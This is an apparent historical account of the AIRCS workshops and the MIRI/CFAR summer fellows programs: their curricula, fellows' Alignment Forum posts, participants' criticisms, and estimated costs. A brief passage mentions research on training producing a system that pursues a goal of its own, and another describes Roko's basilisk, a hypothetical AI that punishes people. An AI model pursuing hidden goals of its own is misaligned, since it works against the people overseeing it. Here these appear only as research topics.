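The organizers revised the workshops throughout the series. In early 2020, one of them said that the curriculum had been changing quite rapidly and that recent workshops had spent a larger share of their time on AI risk, or on biases that seemed to arise when people discussed it. The organizers could only have noticed a problem like the error about levels of abstraction by running the workshops. Neither organization seems to have published the timetable of an early workshop, so it is hard to say how large the shift was.

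Salamon described the process as slower. The staff kept getting bits of feedback and making small adjustments, including some to reduce awkwardness for participants who were also applying for jobs. CFAR also began using parts of the AIRCS curriculum in its other programs.

In summer 2019 the organizers ran a workshop for alumni alongside a standard one. CFAR said only that the alumni workshop let participants take the material "deeper and further". Milchior heard that alumni workshops were more technical. This would have suited participants who already knew the basic arguments, since the standard sessions had to be accessible to complete newcomers.

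In November 2019 Shlegeris said that if he worked on AIRCS full time, he might run more workshops and open them to people without a technical background. He had also been thinking about a "Future Camp", where people would spend a few days learning to think more clearly about the long-term future and about when various technologies might arrive. But Salamon led every AIRCS workshop and didn't have time to run twice as many, so Shlegeris would first have had to train more staff.

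## What happened at the Summer Fellows Program

The summer program lasted about four times as long as an AIRCS workshop. CFAR taught reasoning techniques at both, but summer fellows also spent several days doing research alongside MIRI's staff. In 2018 and 2019, the fellows spent one day publishing their ideas.

### The five editions

| Year | Name | Dates | Length | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
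| 2015 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | July 7 to 26 | 20 days | Unknown, probably more than 14 |
| 2016 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | June 19 to July 3 | 15 or 16 days | 14 |
| 2017 | AI Summer Fellows Program | September 8 to 25 | 18 days | 20 places |
| 2018 | AI Summer Fellows Program | June 27 to July 14 | 18 days | 30 places |
| 2019 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | August 9 to 24 | 16 days | 31 |

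The main missing figure is attendance at the first program, in 2015, for which the organizers had set a minimum of 14. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) called the second program, which 14 people attended, a smaller and more focused version of the first. For 2018, CFAR and MIRI had planned on 20 to 24 fellows. MIRI's total of 30 probably includes its six summer interns, since 24 fellows and six interns make 30.

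In 2015 the organizers looked for mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected fellows to start with very different skill levels, and planned to let them teach each other and to split them into groups where that would help.

The 2016 timetable is the best documented. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the fellows included startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. They then worked together on research topics for three days and had another day off.

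The last three days were for other activities. Fellows practiced forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has people put probabilities on future events and then checks how often they were right. They also met MIRI researchers one to one, planned future collaborations and discussed the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail even when it seems to work. The full schedule accounts for 14 days, which leaves two for arrival and departure. The program set aside only three of the 14 days for research, fewer than for the CFAR retreat. This fits MIRI's description of the program as mainly a way to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, and a crash course in its projects.

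In a retrospective, CFAR (2017) wrote that it had run the first two programs at MIRI's request, but MIRI didn't need one in 2017. CFAR ran one anyway because it wanted to get better at helping people work on AI risk and kept finding promising ideas when it worked with mathematicians and programmers. The program took up nearly all of CFAR's September. *AI Summer Fellows Program*, an announcement by a participating researcher, also named only CFAR as the organizer.

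But MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the program, "with CFAR", among the things MIRI did that year. Both accounts can be true if CFAR led the program and MIRI's researchers helped teach it. MIRI was turning towards engineers at the time and spent part of that summer training candidates for engineering jobs, which may be why it had less need of a program for mathematicians.

The program kept its new name through 2018, when the two organizations again advertised it together. One reader of the announcement regretted that the program clashed with several major AI conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning. An organizer replied that academic schedules and staff availability had limited the dates, and promised to consider the conference calendar the next year. The 2019 program took place in August.

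### The four skills

In 2015, 2018 and 2019 alike, the organizers said they wanted to improve four skills as far as possible. They rewrote the list between 2018 and 2019:

| 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| CFAR's techniques, from its introductory and its more advanced workshops | Understanding how human thinking works in practice, so as to allow for one's own biases and blind spots |
| Clear reasoning about the foundations of AI and other philosophically difficult problems | Clear reasoning, especially deconfusion |
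| Forecasting AI and judging ways to intervene, as in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Knowing where leading researchers disagree, and being able to evaluate their arguments and proposals |
| Technical alignment research, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory | Finding good questions, making progress on them and sharing the results |

The 2018 list included reflection, which concerns how a system can reason about itself, and logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. The organizers also mentioned anthropics, which deals with what people can conclude from the fact that they exist. An example of such reasoning is the objection in the previous section that intelligence may have evolved only through luck.

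The 2019 list focused less on subjects and more on what a good researcher does. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* describes someone who can "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads" and work well with others. Fellows were also to learn which open questions seemed more pressing under different assumptions. This suited a field whose experts disagreed so much, because a fellow who had learned only MIRI's answers would have had trouble judging anyone else's.

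The classes may have changed less than the list did. MIRI published nearly the same text as CFAR but called the four items "overlapping areas" instead of skills. That is probably a better description, because people can hardly find a good research question without noticing that they are confused about something.

### Deconfusion and embedded agency

Fellows were supposed to practice deconfusion, Soares's term for learning to think clearly about a confusing subject. This meant noticing where "the dots don't actually connect", as MIRI put it, and asking why people think they know what they claim to know about the future of AI.

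In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI asked readers how they would have tried to discover calculus in a world that didn't have it. Calculus does make a good example of deconfusion. Before it, anyone who tried to calculate an object's speed at a single instant ran into trouble, because the object covers no distance in no time, and 0/0 has no definite value. Suppose that a ball has rolled t² meters after t seconds. Its average speed over the h seconds that follow t = 3 is:

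((3 + h)² − 3²) / h = 6 + h meters per second

As h shrinks, the average speed approaches 6 meters per second, which calculus defines as the speed at that instant. Careful measurement alone would not have supplied this definition. MIRI thought alignment was still missing some concepts of this kind.

In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant reorganized the Agent Foundations agenda into four areas. He and his colleague Abram Demski later presented them as aspects of embedded agency, the problem facing a system that is part of the world it reasons about. Decision theory is about how such a system should choose between actions. Embedded world-models concern how it can represent a world that is larger than itself and contains it. Robust delegation is about whether it can trust a more capable successor to pursue its goals, and subsystem alignment is about keeping its own parts from pursuing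 other goals.

In a standard example, a program that can read its own code must take either $5 or $10. To compare the options, it works out what would happen if it took the $5. But it may be able to prove from its code that it will take the $10. The assumption that it takes the $5 is then false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption, including that taking the $5 would give the program a million dollars.

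The embedded program needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, a way of saying what would follow if a provably false statement were true. Nobody had a satisfactory theory, and several fellows wrote about the problem.

### The 2019 program

The last program took place in the same Bodega Bay house as the AIRCS workshops. CFAR counted 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers, and described the program as 14 days long, presumably excluding the arrival and departure days.

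Fellows learned CFAR's thinking and conversation techniques, including double crux. They also practiced choosing what to work on based on their own interests and confusions, at least some of the time. This was useful preparation for deconfusion, since someone who only follows a reading list has little reason to pause when an argument stops making sense.

MIRI called its part of the teaching a "breadth-first grounding" in its perspective on AI safety, meaning it covered many topics briefly before going into any deeply. Fellows and MIRI staff then spent several days trying to make progress on open questions. The organizers don't name the questions in their descriptions, so the best guide to them is the posts that fellows wrote near the end of the program.

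Two visitors, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, talked about their own research. Critch had co-founded CFAR and been a researcher at MIRI. Christiano, whose approach also featured at AIRCS, was more optimistic than MIRI about alignment, so fellows could question someone who disagreed with their hosts.

Some of their posts were about Christiano's kind of work. Hjalmar Wijk wrote about what the word "agent" should mean in "prosaic" alignment, Christiano's term for aligning systems built with roughly today's methods. Matthew Graves of MIRI wrote about factored cognition, which means splitting hard questions into smaller ones and which Christiano's proposal relies on.

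### The AI Alignment Writing Day

In 2018 and 2019 the organizers gave everyone at the program a whole day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research. Ben Pace of LessWrong, a related forum about rationality, later collected the posts. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019) lists 28 posts from July 10, 2018, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) lists 32 from August 22, 2019, along with his announcement of the event.

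In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (2019), written the following week, Pace instead counted 34 posts in less than 24 hours. The difference may come from which posts he included. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) names John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" as a highlight of the day, but Pace's list leaves it out. Adding that post and the announcement would bring the total to 34.

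The writing days stand out because MIRI kept most of its own results private by default. They also gave fellows practice in explaining ideas to people who hadn't been part of the original discussions. In 2018 a fellow writing as "Dacyn" posted an argument about conceptual problems with utility functions, which score each outcome by how desirable it is. The last post on that year's list is Dacyn's second attempt at explaining the argument, presumably after readers had misunderstood the first.

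Staff also wrote posts. The 2019 list has 24 authors, not counting one outside co-author. At least four were not fellows: Pace, plus Garrabrant, Demski and Graves from MIRI. If the other 20 were all fellows, about two-thirds of the 31 fellows published something that day. Wentworth wrote four of the listed posts.

The titles of the 2019 posts show the influence of MIRI's recent ideas. Two contain a form of "deconfuse" and two others contain "embedded", but none of the 2018 titles contain either. Soares's post on deconfusion and Demski and Garrabrant's introduction to embedded agency both came out between the two writing days.

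#### What fellows wrote

Wentworth's "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" contains a complete mathematical result. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. MIRI's researchers had built one from an imaginary market. Traders in this market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The prices count as good if no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

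This showed that a market could produce a logical inductor. Wentworth set out to prove the converse, that for any logical inductor there is some market of traders with exactly the same prices. Informally, one might expect this because a very rich trader could offer to buy or sell at the inductor's prices. Nobody could make unlimited profits from these offers, so the trader could stay in business and keep the market at those prices.

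Donald Hobson's post on logical counterfactuals began a longer project. He wanted to base them on something similar to the length of a proof, so he pictured the statements of propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not", as points in an infinite graph. A line connects two statements if a single rule turns one into the other, as with "p and q" and "q and p". Two statements are provably equivalent exactly when a path connects them, so finding a proof means finding a path.

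When Pace asked whether this picture was standard, Hobson replied that the graph wasn't, as far as he knew, and that it might be useful once he had shown how to get counterfactuals out of it, which he hadn't finished doing. In a day, he had produced a clear new way to set up the problem but not a solution.

Daniel Kokotajlo's "The Commitment Races Problem" raised the concern, without formal mathematics, that advanced AI systems might have an incentive to make commitments before they had thought through the consequences. The game of chicken creates a similar incentive. Two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Both drivers therefore want to commit first, but they crash if they do so at the same moment.

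Some of the ideas in Kokotajlo's post predated the writing day. Around December 2018, Demski had turned against updateless decision theory, which roughly tells a system to follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything, and he had talked to Kokotajlo about it. MIRI quoted Demski as saying that the post captured "a good chunk" of his reasons. Pace also said the writing day posts were about ideas that people had already been thinking about. The writing days are therefore better evidence of how much fellows could write up in a day than of how much they could discover.

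#### How much attention the posts got

Forum users vote on posts, and experienced users' votes count for more. "The Commitment Races Problem" has the highest score of either year, at 165. Another post by Kokotajlo, which argued that one project could gain a decisive lead over its rivals even if AI developed gradually, comes second with 122. The median score is 15.5 for 2018 and 23 for 2019. Hobson's post has a score of 20 and no comments on Pace's list. These scores include votes cast in later years and measure popularity among forum users, so they don't show the posts' influence on research.

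The 2018 program may have had more influence through the people it brought together. Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant all posted on that year's writing day. In 2019 they and Chris van Merwijk published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about how training could produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, the danger Soares had illustrated with evolution. Garrabrant thought the paper explained the main difficulties of alignment and was comparable in importance to the introduction to embedded agency in doing so.

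MIRI said that work on the paper had informed the discussion of subsystem alignment in that introduction. The introduction was finished by late November 2018, so the collaboration must have been under way within about four months of the summer program. Four of the five authors had just attended the program, so it plausibly helped, but they could also have met through MIRI's internships or already been working together.

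## What participants reported

Most of what is publicly known about participants' experiences comes from Arthur Milchior, the logician who attended an AIRCS workshop while applying for a MIRI internship and described it at length on his blog. The rest is mainly staff summaries and short online comments.

### Ratings and staff summaries

In its August 2019 newsletter, CFAR wrote that some AIRCS alumni had found jobs or internships in AI safety, and that many more people had had positive experiences at the workshops. It didn't give numbers or say how it knew.

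The newsletter gave no rating for AIRCS or the summer program, but it did give one for a mainline workshop in July 2019. When CFAR asked participants if they were glad they had come, their average answer was 9.6 out of 10, CFAR's best result since January 2016. With an average that high, at most 8% of them can have answered 5 or lower. But they had come for general training in reasoning, and MIRI wasn't using the workshop to consider them for jobs, so their answers are poor evidence about AIRCS.

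The AIRCS staff asked participants for feedback. Milchior filled in a form on the last day, and later said it contained most of the criticisms he went on to publish. The people who came back several times presumably thought the workshops were worth their time, although some may have returned partly to improve their chances of getting a job.

### What Milchior hoped for

In *AIRCS Workshop*, Milchior listed four goals: to find out what people could do to advance AI safety research, to understand why anyone thought the risk was so high, to get the internship, and to see California and meet the rationalists, the community interested in clear thinking that had grown up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. He considered the trip mostly a success and his attempt to understand the risk "kind of a success". He called the other two complete failures.

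He knew MIRI's rejection had probably affected his account. He had tried to write as much as possible before hearing the decision, but MIRI answered quickly and he wrote slowly. He also thought he would have felt less free to describe the workshop if he had got the internship. When staff replied to his post, he told them he had appreciated coming and hoped the post seemed positive overall.

Milchior liked the small groups, which left room for real discussion with the teachers. He was surprised that the conversations between sessions were often far more technical than the sessions. Edward Kmett, MIRI's Haskell expert, also enjoyed these conversations and told Milchior that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at that moment. Inviting Milchior therefore benefited MIRI somewhat, even though it didn't hire him.

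Before the trip, Milchior had read some hostile commentary about MIRI. He could see why people compared it to a cult, since it asked for money to save the world. But MIRI had just paid him the highest wage of his life for a programming test, so he found it hard to be frightened.

### What he could do to help

Milchior had hoped to learn why MIRI wanted to hire developers and what he would do if it hired him. He never asked directly. By the time he might have, he was fairly sure MIRI would turn him down, and reminding the staff why he had come seemed in bad taste.

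Asking might not have helped much. MIRI kept most of its new research private, and Buck Shlegeris, who handled Milchior's application, said elsewhere that he couldn't answer many questions about his own technical work. This explains why staff couldn't describe some of the jobs in detail, but not why a trained logician still had no idea, after four days of classes, how to contribute to the research that MIRI and others had published.

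Kmett gave a more concrete answer in the comments on the post. He looked for obstacles in the research surrounding MIRI's work and tried to remove them by suggesting a different way to think about a problem, offering a software library, or introducing someone useful. He also had projects that wouldn't have worked in private because they needed a lot of outside feedback. These are examples of how a programmer could help, but few people had Kmett's experience or contacts. A staff member at the workshop had only suggested reading an online forum and posting any ideas.

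Shlegeris and Salamon didn't really address this complaint. Salamon listed several paths that participants took after AIRCS, including research at MIRI and elsewhere, but didn't say what someone with Milchior's skills might work on. Milchior decided that his next task was to learn whatever would get him a job. He didn't see how he could help part time if MIRI didn't think he could help full time.

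### The two percent question

Milchior spent many of his conversations asking why he should believe there was at least a 2% chance of every life being destroyed in the next century. He agreed that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous, and he accepted that even a 2% chance would make it worth a hundred researchers' careers to work on the problem.

He thought he was being generous, and a rough calculation supports him. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so a 2% chance of everyone dying means an average of 154 million deaths. If a hundred researchers reduced this risk by a thousandth of its size, they would save an average of 154,000 lives. The staff could therefore justify a hundred careers without arguing that the risk was high, as long as the researchers could make some difference.

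It helps to split the question in two:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AGI arrives this century × chance that it then kills everyone

For example, a 10% chance of AGI and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone give a 2% chance of catastrophe. The answers Milchior reported, such as that progress was very fast, were all about whether AGI would arrive. He had already granted that an unaligned AGI would be dangerous, but he didn't report anyone explaining how likely developers were to build an unaligned one. Even if he had accepted every answer, he would still have needed that probability to estimate the risk.

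Milchior answered the argument about fast progress with an analogy from mathematics. Something that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in n years. This soon becomes enormous but never reaches infinity. He suggested that AGI might be out of reach in the same way. He mistakenly called his infinite number, aleph-null, the smallest uncountable ordinal. It is the size of the set of whole numbers, which is countable, but the mistake doesn't affect his point.

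The analogy shows that fast progress isn't always enough, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is infinitely far away. If AGI required computers to improve by a factor of a million, yearly doubling would achieve that in 20 years, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Human brains are finite, which suggests that matching them is a finite task. Milchior's doubts about research funding were a better argument, because progress could stop before it reached even a finite goal.

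One MIRI staff member told him that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. Even if this was true, it was a good reason for him to keep asking.

### Whether circling had a purpose

Milchior wondered how anyone could tell whether they had done circling, the guided group conversation about feelings, correctly. He gathered that it was partly about putting feelings into words and partly about examining one's own thinking, both of which were familiar to him. When he got stuck on a blog post, he would work out what was wrong and write about that instead, and he often had similar conversations with a partner. Either circling had little to teach him, or he had misunderstood it and done something he already knew how to do. He decided to trust MIRI and wait for the point to become clear.

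Shlegeris, who disliked Milchior's description of circling, had already discussed it with him privately and didn't give a better one in public.

In CFAR's public Q&A of December 2019, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*, a staff member said that CFAR had struggled to explain even to its own staff why it was interested in circling. For a while it had employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways the staff member considered "epistemically unhealthy", or bad for clear thinking. The staff member thought people were right to worry about this.

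CFAR's staff also spent much less time circling than they had a couple of years earlier. Their most experienced colleague in the practice had left, and many of the others felt they were learning less from doing more of it. Milchior's workshop still included three circles in four days. If the staff didn't all share an explanation of what circling was for, it is not surprising that a newcomer left without understanding its purpose.

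### A workshop that was also a job interview

Milchior's main complaint was that MIRI was considering him for an internship while staff asked him to talk openly about his feelings and personal problems. One of the biggest problems he could practice CFAR's techniques on was his lack of a salary, and others, such as deciding where to live, depended on finding a job. The person teaching him to solve these problems might later be asked for an opinion of him, which could affect whether he got the internship. On the last day he had to give feedback on the workshop without knowing whether he had got it. He repeatedly wondered how much to say, which made the workshop hard to enjoy.

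He believed that the staff wanted to meet people and teach interesting things, and that nobody was taking notes. In a one-to-one conversation, someone from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to socialize and perhaps make contacts, not as a job interview. But MIRI was going to use what it learned there anyway, and what it learned led to his rejection half a week later.

During the trip to the beach, Milchior told Shlegeris how awkward this was. Shlegeris could see that circles might be a problem, but said there was nothing he could do. Milchior suggested warning future applicants. He also said he would feel better if he already had an answer, even a rejection, but quickly added that he wasn't asking for one. He later admitted that this was dishonest, because he did want to know but thought that asking would make MIRI less likely to hire him.

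Shlegeris answered several of these points in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop*. He thought he did warn applicants that the workshop could be awkward, and was surprised that Milchior hadn't expected it. Milchior conceded that he might have forgotten the warning or not taken it seriously enough. Milchior had also guessed that MIRI avoided rejecting people on site in case they damaged the building. Shlegeris said he hadn't been worried about that and had needed to talk to his colleagues before deciding.

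This is a good reason not to give a final answer at the beach, but Shlegeris could have immediately shared his earlier guess that Milchior wouldn't be a good fit. Milchior couldn't remember hearing that guess and said it would have helped. He suspected Shlegeris had overestimated how clear he had been. Shlegeris considered himself unusually open with applicants, but said openness often wasn't enough to make everything okay.

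Another applicant had a worse experience of MIRI's communication. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes an application for a software engineering job in February 2020. According to the applicant, MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. This complaint is about hiring rather than a workshop, and the pandemic had disrupted MIRI's plans, but a short email from MIRI could have prevented the complaint.

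Salamon replied to Milchior that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program. Milchior had said so himself and was surprised that she felt the need to clarify it. The workshop's other purposes didn't make it less of an assessment for a job applicant. Salamon also said that his comments made sense to her and that she hoped to find a better format.

The organizers could have partly remedied this by keeping anyone with a say in hiring out of applicants' circles and personal exercises. This might have been difficult with a small staff, but it would have let applicants talk about money without wondering what MIRI would think.

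The conflict also affected the technical sessions. Milchior, for example, did not voice his main objection to the talk on AI timelines. MIRI's applicants had the strongest reasons to hide their disagreements, even though MIRI wanted to know how they thought.

A commenter called Ben, presumably Ben Pace of the LessWrong forum, recognized the problem from other gatherings of rationalists and effective altruists, where people tried to ignore how much a social event could affect their job prospects. He thought it had bothered Milchior more than it bothered the median attendee, and that most people had a strongly positive experience overall. But he considered the problem widespread and didn't know how to solve it. He also saw an advantage in MIRI's approach, since several days of conversation reveal more about how two people might work together than a two-hour interview does.

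### Distress about AI risk

Milchior had the impression that plenty of people panicked once they really understood the risk, but he didn't report panicking himself or seeing anyone else panic. The evidence that participants became distressed about AI comes mainly from staff, particularly from Salamon's list of confusions she had seen in newcomers.

Milchior thought the staff "really cared" about participants and wanted to be sure they could cope. He thought Salamon's supposed rule about not raising AI safety with unwilling listeners protected other people in the same way. For example, it let participants recommend a book as long as they warned the person to read it only when ready. Milchior doubted that people who had never had an anxiety attack could know whether they were ready.

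Shlegeris called this a substantial misunderstanding, and Salamon said the rule was only her own habit, with exceptions. When people asked her whether they should tell others about AI risk, she often described her own caution. Milchior replied that he had taken it as a general rule of good behavior, like not showing pictures of slaughterhouses to people who hadn't chosen to see them. Salamon's correction makes clear what she meant to teach, but Milchior had described her habits fairly accurately, and participants could easily have mistaken them for a rule.

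The staff's caution made it harder for participants to learn why the staff were worried. The MIRI researcher had a humane reason for not wanting to explain to everyone why they were going to die, but Milchior felt that such an explanation was "kind of the point of being there". He had to ask one staff member after another how large the risk was. A lecture with a warning beforehand could have given people like him the whole argument while letting others stay away.

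Salamon also seems to have been careful about what she wrote on the whiteboard. During the exercise on reasons not to think about AI risk, Milchior brought up "a theory we are not allowed to discuss". He said that if it were true, thinking about the subject would be a very bad idea. As he expected, she didn't write it down. He was probably referring to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it, so just learning about the idea would put someone at risk. Milchior didn't record Salamon's reason for leaving it off the whiteboard, but she may have wanted to avoid frightening anyone.

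The exercises might have upset some people too. During CFAR's question session, somebody wrote that they thought they had damaged something psychologically and that it had taken six months to repair. Another person, who had been wondering how often circling had harmful side effects, asked what had happened. People also practice circling outside CFAR, so this may have had nothing to do with AIRCS. Still, it suggests that the staff needed to watch for harm from the techniques as well as from the subject.

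Salamon wrote about this danger around the same time, in early 2020. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she distinguished puzzles that help people see the world more accurately from those that lead them to hide part of it from themselves or others. She considered this distinction almost necessary for developing psychological techniques that help people rather than harm them, and wished she had understood it explicitly when CFAR began. She evidently thought well-meant techniques could do harm, though this isn't evidence that AIRCS harmed anyone.

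### Other participants

A commenter called Mark told Milchior that he had also attended AIRCS and left similarly confused, and that Milchior wasn't at fault. Mark thought Milchior had understood the arguments about risk rather well and that MIRI had lost out by not hiring him. An organizer then pointed out that Mark had actually attended "CFAR for ML", the one-off workshop in 2016. Mark had assumed it was a prototype for AIRCS because many of Milchior's descriptions matched his own memories.

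Mark's comment therefore isn't a second account of AIRCS, but the organizer admitted that Mark might well have formed the same impressions at a recent AIRCS workshop. The similarity suggests that CFAR already had trouble explaining how its exercises related to AI before it started the series with MIRI.

Pace, who organized writing days at the summer program, commented on CFAR's events more generally in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*. He said at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events probably hadn't read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. He felt they didn't share the series' approach to reasoning or see a need to turn their beliefs into explicit arguments that others could build on. He increasingly felt the same way about the staff.

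CFAR's staff welcomed the criticism. One of them replied that many participants hadn't read the Sequences even at the first paid workshops in 2013, partly because CFAR wanted to teach a wider range of people. Among the staff, five had read the series, two had read about a third of it, and two had read little. CFAR planned to give its staff sabbatical months the next year, partly so they would have time to read it.

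In the same discussion, a writer credited CFAR's mentorship training, and conversations with and about a CFAR instructor, for a series of posts about the mind. The writer probably wouldn't have started the series without them. This is a specific benefit, but it came from another program.

The summer program is harder to judge from what its fellows wrote, because their posts from the writing days were about alignment rather than the program itself. The posts show that many fellows were willing to work hard on the subject and share their ideas, but the organizers had set aside a day for this. A fellow could have published a good post and still thought two weeks was too long or disliked the reasoning exercises.

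### How representative these accounts are

Few participants have described their experiences in any detail, although the two programs together had several hundred places. Milchior attended one of at least 17 AIRCS workshops. If each had about 20 participants, as he thought his did, the series had about 340 places rather than roughly 250. The summer program had about 110 more, counting only the 14 people the organizers required in 2015.

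Milchior's account is good evidence that certain things could happen at a workshop, especially since the staff confirmed several of them, but it can't show how common they were. It is more reliable about his own feelings than about what others said. For example, the researcher David Dalrymple corrected Milchior's description of a talk, and Milchior then said he was becoming frightened by how many things he had got wrong. He left the post unchanged, apart from adding a link to Shlegeris's reply, because he wanted it to record how he had felt at the time.

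The few people who wrote about the workshops may also have been unusual. Suppose 10% of 250 participants were unhappy, and unhappy people were ten times as likely to write about the workshops in public. If the 225 happy participants produced 9 posts, the 25 unhappy ones would produce 10. More than half of the posts would be negative even though 90% of participants were happy.

The bias could also be positive, because AI safety was a small field and someone who hoped to work in it had reason not to criticize two of its best-known organizations. MIRI was open about the criticism in Milchior's review, and linked to the review and the staff's replies in its newsletter in early 2020.

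The feedback forms would be better evidence than anything people chose to publish, because participants filled them in whether or not they wanted to write publicly about the workshop. But anyone still waiting to hear about a job, as Milchior was, would have had a reason to be polite on the form.

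## What the workshops cost and who paid

### What participants paid

AIRCS was free for participants. On the workshops' web page, MIRI promised to cover lodging, meals and all travel costs from anywhere in the world. The summer program was also free, including food and lodging, but the organizers' help with travel varied from year to year.

Free places suited AIRCS because MIRI was looking for engineers who might never have considered working on alignment. Someone who was still deciding whether to take the subject seriously would probably not have paid for a flight to California. But without fees, MIRI and CFAR had to fund the workshops from other sources.

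CFAR depended mainly on donors for its other work as well. It received about $1.5 million in 2019 through December 1, with 84% from grants and 16%, about $240,000, from workshop revenue. The workshop revenue may include some of what MIRI paid CFAR for the free programs.

### How MIRI and CFAR divided the cost

MIRI paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent some of its researchers to help run the workshops. CFAR provided instructors, organizers and the use of its house. AIRCS started as a fairly independent project that occasionally used CFAR's logistical support, and CFAR put more work into it over time.

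CFAR evidently paid some of the costs up front and then sought reimbursement from MIRI. On December 1, 2019, it was expecting roughly $215,000 from MIRI for AIRCS and the summer program. That would cover nearly two months of CFAR's expected spending in 2020, which was about $115,000 a month. The arrangement may have been different in 2017, when CFAR ran the summer program on its own initiative.

CFAR's own contribution was largely staff time, about a third of which went to AIRCS. In 2018 CFAR spent approximately $2.6 million, and about 25% of that went to salaries. A third of its staff's time therefore cost roughly:

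$2.6 million × 25% ÷ 3 ≈ $217,000

The workshops were also hard on the people who ran them. In its year-end update, CFAR wrote that staff worked nearly all their waking hours during workshops and typically spent about a third of their workdays at them. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. CFAR was considering working in three-month sprints with a month off between them. A former employee who had also left fairly burnt out replied that a shortage of operations staff had little to do with the problem. AIRCS was only one of several programs, so it can't explain all of the strain on staff.

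CFAR bought the house in Bodega Bay in 2018 and spent roughly $1 million, about 40% of its spending that year, on buying and renovating it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit founded by CFAR's co-founder Andrew Critch, gave $800,000 for the down payment. According to CFAR, owning a venue reduced the money and time it needed to run workshops. AIRCS shared this benefit with CFAR's other programs.

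### What the tax filings show

In 2018, the first year of AIRCS, MIRI spent $3,660,550, including $273,568 on conferences and meetings. These figures are from its Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year, as shown on Civic Intelligence's web page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The return has no separate line for AIRCS.

MIRI listed only $14,972 under travel that year, or about $125 for each of the roughly 120 AIRCS places. That would not have covered many participants' flights to California, so MIRI must have recorded most of their travel somewhere else.

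The form also divides spending by purpose. MIRI put $66,287 under outreach, which it described as including workshops but which also had to cover publications and conference attendance. Even if MIRI had spent all of it on AIRCS, that would have been only about $550 per participant for flights, lodging and food. MIRI therefore probably counted much of the workshops' cost as research, its only other program category, and most of it as conferences and meetings.

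CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 is even less specific. It divides $1,923,972 of program spending among main workshops, research and training, and "specialized programs". AIRCS presumably belonged to the specialized programs, since that category covered work that was neither a main workshop nor directly related to research and training. But CFAR was also the legal home of two summer programs for students, which would fit the same description.

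The return and CFAR's financial overview also measure different things. Civic Intelligence's *Center for Applied Rationality* gives CFAR's total expenses for 2018 as $2,329,592, compared with $2.6 million in the overview. The overview leaves out several independently managed projects that CFAR housed, such as the LessWrong forum. But it includes the money for the house, most of which an accountant would record as an asset, not an expense.

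### A rough cost per participant

The available figures allow a rough estimate of the direct cost of a place, meaning mainly travel, food and other expenses that the organizers would not have had without the workshop. For 2018, suppose that MIRI's whole line for conferences and meetings went to the eight AIRCS workshops, with 15 people each, and the 30 places in the summer program:

$273,568 ÷ (8 × 15 + 30) ≈ $1,820 per place

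This figure probably includes some money MIRI spent on sending its staff to conferences, and it may leave out workshop costs that MIRI recorded elsewhere, for example as payments to contractors.

The reimbursements that CFAR was expecting give a separate estimate for 2019, when there were eight workshops and 31 summer fellows:

$215,000 ÷ (8 × 15 + 31) ≈ $1,420 per place

This figure is probably a minimum, because MIRI may have already repaid CFAR for earlier workshops that year and may have bought some of the flights itself. If the AIRCS workshops had 20 participants each, as Arthur Milchior thought his did, the figure falls to about $1,130.

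MIRI's plans for 2020 suggest an upper limit. MIRI planned to spend $6.8 million and run ten AIRCS workshops. A reader of its fundraiser added up three items for personnel, which came to $5.47 million. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, explained that another item of about $0.8 million, the "cost of doing business", covered rent, insurance, software and similar expenses. If these items didn't overlap and none of them included workshop expenses, the rest of the budget was:

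$6.8 million − $5.47 million − $0.8 million = $0.53 million

Even if MIRI had spent all of this on AIRCS, that would have been about $53,000 per workshop, or $3,500 for each of 15 participants. The average direct cost per participant was therefore probably between $1,100 and $3,500, and perhaps a little under $2,000.

The averages for 2018 and 2019 cover both programs, but a summer fellow needed food and a bed for about two weeks and an AIRCS participant for only four days. If the cost per person were proportional to the length of stay, the $215,000 would come to about $940 for an AIRCS participant and $3,300 for a fellow. The real gap must have been smaller, because a flight costs the same however long the passenger stays.

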